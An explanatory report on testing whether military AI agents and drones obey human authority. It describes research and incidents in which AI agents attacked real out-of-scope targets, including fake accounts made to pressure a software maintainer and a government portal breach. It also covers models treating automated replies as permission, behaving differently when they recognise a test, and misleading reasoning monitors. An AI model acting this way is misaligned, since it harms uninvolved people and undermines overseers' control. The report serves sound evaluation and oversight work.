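The increase reflects both willingness and skill. Some runs ended because the model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA or get a disposable email address, so a more skilful model would reach the last stage more often even if it were no more willing to try. The figures are also less precise than 500 runs would suggest, because the five runs of each scenario tend to go alike. The test is closer to 100 independent trials, which would put the margin of error on 29% at about nine percentage points either way. That is still far too small to explain the gap between Astra and its predecessors.

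Clearer orders made Astra much less likely to act against outside targets. In the ten scenarios that had triggered this behavior most in early trials, it did so in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added one line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs, or 8%, even though the instructions were now unambiguous. With so few runs, the true rate for those scenarios could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The rate for ordinary tasks is probably much lower, because the researchers had picked the worst cases.

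The results on asking for permission are the most useful for anyone writing a military test. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. A tester who scored only whether a model asked would rank Astra first of the three for handing decisions back to people. But no person was there to answer. Astra always received the same automated message, which told it to proceed using its "best judgement", and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after its reasoning had identified the message as automated.

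An authority test of this item should therefore include replies that don't answer the question, and a system should pass only if it waits for a real answer. Engineers could also reduce the risk by changing the automated reply to a refusal that only a named officer can lift.

In contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra breaks restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Both results could be right, since AISI built its scenarios around one type of failure that had already occurred, and OpenAI's safeguards are designed to stop such attacks in normal use. A military buyer who saw only one result would misjudge how the update had changed the model.

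### What a model answers and what it does

AISI has good evidence that asking a model whether it would stay in scope doesn't work, though it would take far fewer resources than running hundreds of simulations. During one of AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described these people as simulated.

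Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, went back to the point just before the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary, adding as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was real. They then either let the model resume its task, with simulated replies, or asked it directly whether the attack was in scope and would hurt anyone.

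After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every run that resumed the task. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That figure may overstate how often the model would ignore a real order, because a real order would normally come from the user and not from the model's own notes.

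Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause real harm. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in three models, all from Anthropic.

Reading a model's reasoning is only a partial remedy. Possible harm to real people appeared in the reasoning in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also produced bad arguments for going ahead. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. A monitor that relies on the reasoning would classify the target as a simulated person and allow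 the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar attack for this reason.

The Pentagon's AI guidebook recommends decision records. These are weaker evidence for a language model than for the patrol drone because the model's written reasoning can be wrong about the situation, so testers should score what the agent did.

### One failure caught before release, and several caught later

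OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

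This is the clearest case so far of a scope test catching a problem before customers could use the system. The timing helped because no customer depended on the model yet. OpenAI does not appear to have published the failure rate or the pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model did or how strict the test was.

Other failures were discovered after agents had acted against real targets. Help Net Security lists three of the incidents below, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers the other two.

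| What the agents did | Who brought it to light | When |
|---|---|---|
| Broke out of an OpenAI cyber test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July |
| Entered the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's cyber tests | Anthropic | 30 July |
| Took 19 out-of-scope actions during AISI's cyber tests | AISI | 28 July |
| Broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company in a test of OpenAI models | Irregular, an outside firm that tests for OpenAI | OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August |
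| Broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Australia's prime minister confirmed it | Late September |

The delays varied widely. On 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The breaches by Anthropic's models went back to April, three months before the company disclosed them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert.

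AISI then examined 122 runs and found out-of-scope actions in ten. These were one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (about 21%). A week before the alert, AISI had published its finding that models cheated throughout its cyber tests. It had measured this tendency to cheat in simulation and was still running the models with real internet access.

The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off their makers' filters. Those choices made the attacks possible, and better isolation would have prevented them. But an authority test is meant to show whether a system stays within its orders when it is able to exceed them, so a drone that stays in its patrol area only because it is short of fuel hasn't passed the test.

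### When a model recognises a test

AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its experiment on the Mythos attack because the model recognised too often that it was in a simulation for the results to be very informative. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias results in either direction.

It can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in the runs that AISI examined, and Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model more often reasoning that someone might be testing its conduct. The arithmetic shows how misleading this could be. Let $a$ be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, $r_1$ its failure rate in those trials, and $r_0$ its failure rate in the rest. The tester measures

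$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0$$

Suppose a planning agent obeys every order cancellation when it recognises a test and ignores 10% of them otherwise. If it recognises one test in five, the tester measures a failure rate of 8%. If an update only makes it better at spotting tests, so that it recognises nine in ten, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the agent ignores as many cancellations in service as before.

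Awareness can also make a model look worse, because a model that concludes its targets are simulated may treat an attack on them as harmless. Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of Astra's behaviour. This is a reasonable objection to the 29% figure, but Mythos 5 used the same justification while attacking real people. AISI therefore recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

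On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It cited evaluation awareness as one reason for caution.

A model may also behave differently only under a condition the tests never include, and then no number of clean tests would reveal it. Researchers are working on ways to detect this, but testers don't yet have a dependable one. In late 2025 AISI compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It also reported, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that tampering with a model's training data may be easier than people had believed. In September 2026 AISI still called it an urgent and open problem to find failures unlike those of earlier models.

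### A plan for testing command agents

The August 2026 paper by Richard, Frase and colleagues applies these concerns to military command and control. They reviewed 26 documents, mostly from Western armed forces, and collected 240 test practices. From these they identified eight assumptions behind ordinary testing, which fall into four groups:

- Testers can describe in advance what a system may do and what information it will receive.
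- Results stay valid from one trial to the next, and until somebody changes the system.
- Parts that worked when tested alone will work in the same way together.
- A human supervisor has the understanding, authority and time to step in.

AI agents weaken all of them. If an agent replaced the navy's onshore planning program, which kept cancelling the patrol drone's recall, it would choose which databases to consult, so testers couldn't list its inputs. It would also keep notes from one watch to the next, so after a month it might behave differently even though its version number hadn't changed.

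Richard and colleagues propose ten claims that a test programme could try to support. Testing several of them would produce measurements relevant to how a system responds to human control.

The first thing to measure is how much an agent varies when it repeats the same task from the same starting notes. Without that figure, testers can't tell a changed agent from an ordinary bad run. They should also judge every step that an agent takes, because a good final plan may hide a forbidden step on the way. Long tasks make this important. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving its scope at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 steps is

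$$1-0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

This assumes the steps are independent, but in practice each step affects the next. Testers should therefore apply the rule of three to whole missions. A test of 300 missions without a violation supports an upper bound of 1% on the chance of a violation per mission. Counting its 60,000 steps as separate trials would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

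The paper also calls for evidence that an authorised correction reaches every part of the system in time for the mission, which is the measurement closest to a recall test. If a captain cancels a patrol at 14:00, the main agent may delete it at once while a summary held by a second agent still lists it as unfinished. The second agent could then send the drone out again at 14:10. Testers could cancel a task, search for every surviving copy, and record how long it takes for every part of the system to stop acting on the old order.

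To detect changes after deployment, the paper suggests keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and giving it and the deployed version the same sample of live inputs. This resembles the differential testing in the Pentagon's binding manual. For military systems, the sample would have to include cancelled orders.

Groups of agents need their own tests, because tests of a single agent miss behaviour that depends on agents interacting. The paper cites an experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model alone complied in under 3% of cases. The attack on Hugging Face was larger. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board.

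The paper covers the checklist item on keeping to assigned limits best. It recommends giving each agent a narrow mission and checking dangerous actions against written rules before the agent takes them. Those rules can require permission for certain actions, which partly covers the item on asking for input. The paper also proposes recording who delegated what to whom, which is relevant to the item on authorised people. One of its scenarios involves allies with different chains of command, but it doesn't include a test of conflicting orders. It suggests comparing an agent's picture of the world with the truth, but not comparing what the operator's screen shows with what the agent is doing. It also has no test for orders about lost links.

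The paper's largest gap is human supervision. Richard and colleagues name it as one of the four groups of assumptions but do not assess how to test it, because that would require studies of people, which their documents did not cover. The paper proposes ways to check whether a cancellation spreads through the software, but not whether an officer would notice in time that an order needed cancelling, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to do.

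The paper also does not specify how much an agent's behaviour must change before somebody retests or withdraws it. Nobody has tried the proposals on a military command system, and many of the methods come from early research papers. According to the paper, classified programmes may already do some of this work.

### From language models to vehicles

The paper excludes older forms of machine learning and rule-based systems, which together make up much of the software that steers drones. The numbers from frontier models don't transfer to that software, so AISI's 29% doesn't estimate how often a drone boat would leave its patrol area. A network that turns camera images into rudder angles can't open a fake account, misread an automated reply or reason about whether it is in a simulation.

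The methods transfer better. Testers can put a vehicle in a situation where the permitted way to succeed has failed but a forbidden way is available, as AISI did in its hacking exercises. For the patrol drone, testers could have a smuggler's boat leave the patrol area after a long chase. If engineers trained the drone by rewarding interceptions, it would be most likely to break its limits in this situation.

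A vehicle can also behave differently in tests without recognising that it is being tested. Its controller may respond to any input that differs between testing and the open sea, such as the cleaner radar picture in a simulator. Testers can look for this by changing one such detail at a time, which is easier with a radar picture than with the documents an AI model reads. Vehicles are also easier to constrain, because a simple monitor can enforce a minimum height or a boundary, while no numerical limit can identify a deceptive email.

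The findings apply most directly where a language model gives orders to a vehicle. A drone may respond correctly to every order and still fly a patrol that its captain has cancelled, because the language model agent on shore sent it a valid order. To find that fault, testers would have to cancel the patrol through the agent and then watch where the drone goes.

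## After fielding: the 2026 audit of ten Pentagon AI projects

A navy can still detect when a drone in service begins to ignore recall orders, provided someone records each order and the drone's response. An October 2026 audit partly shows whether Pentagon projects plan to monitor for such changes.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The deputy secretary of defense set out the approach's six tenets in a 2021 memo. The tenets encourage real-time monitoring of AI, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo and not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

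GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post, lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. Most of the survey answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

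| What GAO asked about | What the ten answered |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said the project had none |
| Bodies to oversee AI, set up in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
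| Oversight activities, set up in guidance | Seven had taken steps |

The six officials who had identified risks may have the better projects, since every system used in combat carries risks and those teams had at least looked for them. The four officials who had identified none are more of a concern, unless their projects had barely begun.

Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so the three who didn't know about monitoring may have meant that nobody had decided yet. The decision may also have belonged to another office. But a programme can't leave monitoring until the end. If engineers build a drone that records its camera pictures but not its orders, the navy will have to update the software and test the update before it can monitor recalls.

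The seven yes answers are less reassuring than they seem because GAO asked about a system's outputs. A target recogniser's outputs are labels on a picture, which don't show whether the system stops when told.

### What ten projects can show

Officials at the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, counted 378 AI projects in February 2026 and told GAO that the true number was probably higher. If GAO had chosen its ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a rate of 7% to 65% across all projects, or roughly 25 to 250 of the 378. GAO makes no such estimate and warns that the ten can't represent the whole department. The survey gives each service or agency equal weight, regardless of how many projects it has.

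The survey does show that the tenets don't guarantee a monitoring plan. In the summer of 2025, four years after the memo, officials on three projects could not say whether anyone would monitor their system once it was in use, and one such project would have been enough to show this.

The answers also predate the January 2026 strategy that told the department to become an "AI-first" force and the presidential memorandum of June 2026. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so it can't show whether either document made monitoring more or less common.

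### Three people for 378 projects

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for it. By February 2026 the division had filled three, and CDAO officials thought it unlikely to fill more during a restructuring, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

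If those three people split the 378 projects evenly, each would have 126 projects and less than two working days a year for each one. But their job is to write guidance that the services carry out, so the size of the staff matters less than it would for a team of inspectors. Three people could write one good standard for logging orders that every project could use.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's components are meant to share methods, was responsible for spreading such a standard. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so officials answered almost the whole survey while it was idle. Officials from four components told GAO that working together could have eased problems they had during those months. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's concern that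 another lapse would leave the department unable to resolve problems such as different interpretations of the same guidance. In monitoring, for example, the Navy might count a system's response to a recall command as late after five seconds and the Air Force after thirty.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but the report had been out for only eight days. A stronger reason to doubt that it will act on staffing is that the CDAO had told the auditors it was unlikely to hire.

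### Recording orders and responses

To monitor its patrol drone properly, the navy would need to know, for every order, who sent it and when, which software version the drone was running, what the drone was doing at the time, when it began to comply, and what the operator's screen showed.

The navy can't rely on the drone to record all of this. The patrol drone reads orders only when its tracker has no firm hold on a boat. Suppose the operator sends a recall, the tracker keeps hold of the boat for another 70 seconds, and the drone turns one second after reading the order. If the drone starts its clock when it reads an order, its log will show a response time of one second, while the operator's console will show 71 seconds. If the drone never reads the order, its log will have no entry for it. Engineers therefore have to match every order in the console's log with the drone's track on radar,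 and investigate any order that has no response.

They also have to distinguish a delay in the drone's response from a delay in the radio link. If the receiver timestamps each message on arrival, before the autonomy software handles it, they can tell how much of the 71 seconds the message spent in transit.

None of this requires access to the AI's internals, which matters because, as Bot Mutiny reports, an Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A navy can time a recall without knowing how the tracker works. But it needs the supplier to give each version its own label, or it may unknowingly mix records from different versions. The logging tools must also run where the system runs. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many weapons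 will send their data.

### Checking a version before it takes over

Service logs reveal a fault only after a drone has obeyed some orders late. The navy can find many faults sooner by running a fixed set of authority tests on every new version. The set might include 60 recalls, some during a search, more during chases of small boats and ferries, and some with a poor radio link. Because the tests stay the same, testers can compare this month's version with last spring's. But developers learn the set and may tune the drone to it, so testers should add a few new trials each time and keep them private.

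They can also run the new version in shadow. The old software flies the drone, while the new software receives the same sensor data and the same orders but has no connection to the controls. When an operator sends a recall during a chase, engineers compare the commands:

1. One second after the recall, the old version commands a turn for home. The new one, with its better tracker, still commands pursuit.
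2. The drone turns, because the old version is flying it.
3. Five seconds later the boat leaves the camera's view. The new tracker loses its target, reads the recall and commands a turn for home.

An engineer who checked only whether the new version eventually obeyed would pass it, even though in the air it would have kept the boat in view and gone on chasing. After the first disagreement, the new version is reacting to a flight it would not have flown. Engineers should therefore score the first second or two after each order, then repeat any disagreement in a simulator with the new version in control.

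Shadow running depends on real orders, which may be rare. A crew that recalls its drone twice a month will produce little data to compare. The navy could have crews send a practice recall at a random moment on every patrol, which would also keep the operators used to sending recalls.

### How many recalls it takes to notice

Suppose that 1% of recalls in a fleet of patrol drones are late, meaning the drone takes more than five seconds to turn, and that an update raises the share to 3%. How many recalls must the navy log to detect the increase?

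The first late recall proves nothing, because the old version produced one in every hundred. The navy needs an alarm level high enough that ordinary bad luck seldom reaches it. If it logs $n$ recalls and sounds the alarm at $c$ or more late ones, the chance of an alarm is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

where $p$ is the true share of late recalls. Setting $p$ to 0.01 gives the chance of a false alarm, and setting it to 0.03 gives the chance of catching the change.

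| Recalls logged | Alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 1% | Alarm if the rate is now 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 late | 2% | 35% |
| 300 | 7 late | 3% | 80% |
| 400 | 8 late | 5% | 91% |

The navy needs about 300 recalls to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that the share of late recalls has risen from 1% to 3% since the update. A fleet of fifty drones, each recalled once a week, would reach that number in six weeks, while a single drone would take almost six years. The navy should expect nine late recalls in those 300, compared with three before the update, so about six extra failures would happen on real patrols during that time.

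The calculation depends on several assumptions, and most of them are generous.

- **The navy knows the old rate.** If it estimated 1% from three late recalls in 300, the true rate could have been anything from 0.2% to 2.9%. When both rates are estimates, the navy needs about 600 recalls with each version.
- **Recalls are independent.** One storm can make ten recalls late in an afternoon, which would set off the alarm without any change in the drone.
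- **The mix stays the same.** If crews begin to recall drones more often during chases, the share of late recalls can rise with no change in the software.
- **The log is complete.** Missing entries do the most harm if they are the orders that the drone never read.
- **The rate jumps once and stays there.** If it creeps up over a year, the first 300 recalls will look nearly normal.

Sorting the log by situation can make detection much easier. Suppose one recall in ten comes during a chase and the update affects only those. For the overall rate of late recalls to reach 3%, the rate during chases must have risen from 1% to 21%. An alarm at three late recalls among the 30 chase recalls, out of 300 in total, would catch the change 97% of the time and give a false alarm only 0.3% of the time. The navy needs no extra data for this, because the improvement comes from separating the chase recalls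 from the 270 that the update didn't affect.

Recording the response time in seconds, rather than just whether it was late, can help even more. If response times follow a bell curve and the update slows every response a little, a rise from 1% to 3% late means the whole curve has shifted by about 0.45 standard deviations. About 31 recalls would give the navy the same 80% chance of detecting that shift in the average, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. But the average would do little to reveal a fault like the patrol drone's, where most responses are as quick as ever and a few never come, so a good monitor also tracks the slowest cases.

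The table assumes that the navy counts once, at the end. An official who checks every morning and raises the alarm at the first figure that looks bad will raise false alarms far more than 3% of the time. Engineers handle this with a running score called a cumulative sum. Each late recall adds 54 points, each prompt one subtracts a point, and the score never falls below zero. The 54 comes from comparing how much more likely each result is at a late rate of 3% than at 1%. At a late rate of 1%, a hundred recalls lower the score by 45 points on average, so it stays near zero. At 3%, they raise it by 65. With an alarm at 200 points, the navy would usually learn of the change within a few hundred recalls, without having to guess when it would come. A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection.

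Someone also needs to decide beforehand what happens after an alarm. For the patrol drone, the operators could restore the previous version that same day and then investigate. If the alarm is only noted in a monthly report, the six weeks become ten.

### Who would make it happen

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires programmes to collect data after fielding, but it applies only to weapons. The Pentagon's binding test manual lets each programme choose what triggers new tests. The tenets cover everything else, but they are not binding.

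GAO had already written in 2022 that AI in service needs continuous monitoring in case new data harm its performance, according to HS Today's *'Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions' Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. The January 2026 strategy also focuses on performance, directing the department to use metrics of what new AI does for the mission. Somebody has to add a metric for how systems respond to orders. The Pentagon's operational test office would be the natural candidate, if the proposed cuts leave it enough staff.

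The log matters more under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, which bars repeat safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk. Evidence of such a risk must then come from other sources, such as a rise in late recalls during chases or a disagreement in a shadow run. A programme could collect both without losing the time the memo is meant to save.

It is less clear who would keep the log for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced the command in September 2026, long after the directive assigned testing duties. If the services keep the authority to test, a drone could pass under Navy rules and then fly for a command with different crews and tactics. If the command tests its own drones, the people who want them in service will also decide whether they are ready. But the command would have the operators, the logs and the most practical knowledge, and an outside office that had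 to request each file would learn of problems late. It would be sensible for the command to run the tests and keep the logs, and for an independent office to set the pass marks and read the raw data directly.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted by KJZZ. He called it unacceptable that the Pentagon runs on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the national security risks of moving too slowly in it "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

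The argument is a serious one, because delay can also lead to deaths. Soldiers who wait six months for a better defence against drones spend those months under attack with a worse one. The restrictions on Patriot after Nathan White's death carried a similar risk.

A hypothetical example shows when the argument holds. An update to a counter-drone weapon would save two lives a month, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it contains a hidden fault that would kill five people before anyone noticed. Fielding it untested would therefore cause an average of 0.5 deaths from the fault. A perfect test would prevent those deaths, but if it took a month, the delay would lead to two others, so testing would do more harm than good. If the test took three days, the delay would lead to only 0.2 deaths, so testing would save lives overall.

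On these numbers, Hegseth is right about committees that take months, but wrong if he also means tests that take a few days. If the fault could kill fifty people, such as the passengers of an airliner, the month-long test would also be worth doing.

Critics reject the idea that safety and speed compete. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations. He argued that testing helps operators understand what a system can't do, and that they need to recognise when to keep a decision for themselves. GAO similarly describes Responsible AI as a way for soldiers to adopt AI quickly and with confidence. This is partly right, since a crew that has seen a drone ignore a recall may refuse to use it. But some tests do delay useful weapons, and the argument for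 those tests should be that they are worth the delay.

In a letter of 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that recent events had made them worry about how far agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

"Imperfect alignment" also covers very different faults. A navy may reasonably accept a drone that misses one smuggler in five and improve it later. But if a drone ignores recalls, every other fault becomes harder to contain, because the crew relies on recall to deal with them.

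### Systems that keep changing

Approval before fielding suits a weapon that stays the same, but if a weapon changes every month, the navy could gradually expand its permitted uses, much as countries license pilots. A student pilot flies with an instructor, then alone, and only much later with paying passengers, and must show enough skill at each stage before moving to the next.

| Stage | What the patrol drone may do | Recalls without a late response needed to move up |
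|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search an empty range, unarmed | 300 |
| 2 | Chase boats, unarmed | 300 during a chase |
| 3 | Chase boats, armed, away from other traffic | 3,000 during a chase, most of them in a simulator that testers have checked against live flights |
| 4 | Patrol busy waters, armed | None, but monitoring continues |

Unlike a pilot, a drone may get new software overnight, so the licence must belong to a version of the software and not to the aircraft. An update would send the drone back a stage or two, depending on what it changed, instead of to the beginning.

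Software has an advantage over pilots here, because fifty drones can gain experience with the same version at once. The navy could put each update on five of them first. If each of the five were recalled once a week during a chase, as practice, that would produce 20 recalls in four weeks. If the update made the drones ignore one in five of these recalls, the navy would have a 99% chance of seeing it happen at least once, while the other 45 drones were still flying the old version. Those 45 are also a good comparison because they fly in the same weather and chase the same boats, so a storm that slows every drone won't look like a fault in the update.

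The other approach is to approve some changes before anyone makes them. American regulators allow this for medical devices. The maker describes the changes it expects, how it will test each one and what limits it will respect, and a change that follows the approved plan needs no new application. A plan for the patrol drone might allow engineers to retrain the tracker on new pictures of boats as often as they like, provided that they do not change the code that handles orders, the new version responds on time in all 300 tests of a recall during a chase, and an alarm in service automatically restores the old version. A new operating state or a new kind of target would fall outside the plan and need officials' approval.

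The second condition would have stopped the update, but the first alone would not have, because the engineers who broke the drone's recall did not change the recall code. Whoever approves such a plan should therefore give more weight to how the whole drone must behave than to which files the engineers may edit.

Unlike most medical devices, a weapon also faces an opponent. If the opponent learns that the plan tests recall commands only over a clear radio link, it has a reason to jam the link. The navy can keep the exact trials secret and change some of them each month, as long as the pass mark stays the same.

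Neither approach works directly for a drone that learns as it flies, because there is no new version to license or to check against a plan. The navy can create one by having the drone record what happens on patrol and training a copy of its software on those records on shore. Once a week, the navy would freeze the copy and put it through the recall tests. The drone would keep its current software until a copy passes. Weekly updates may be too slow against an enemy who changes tactics every day. In those cases, the navy could let the drone learn to recognise new targets in flight, keep the software that handles orders fixed, and send the drone a practice recall every day.
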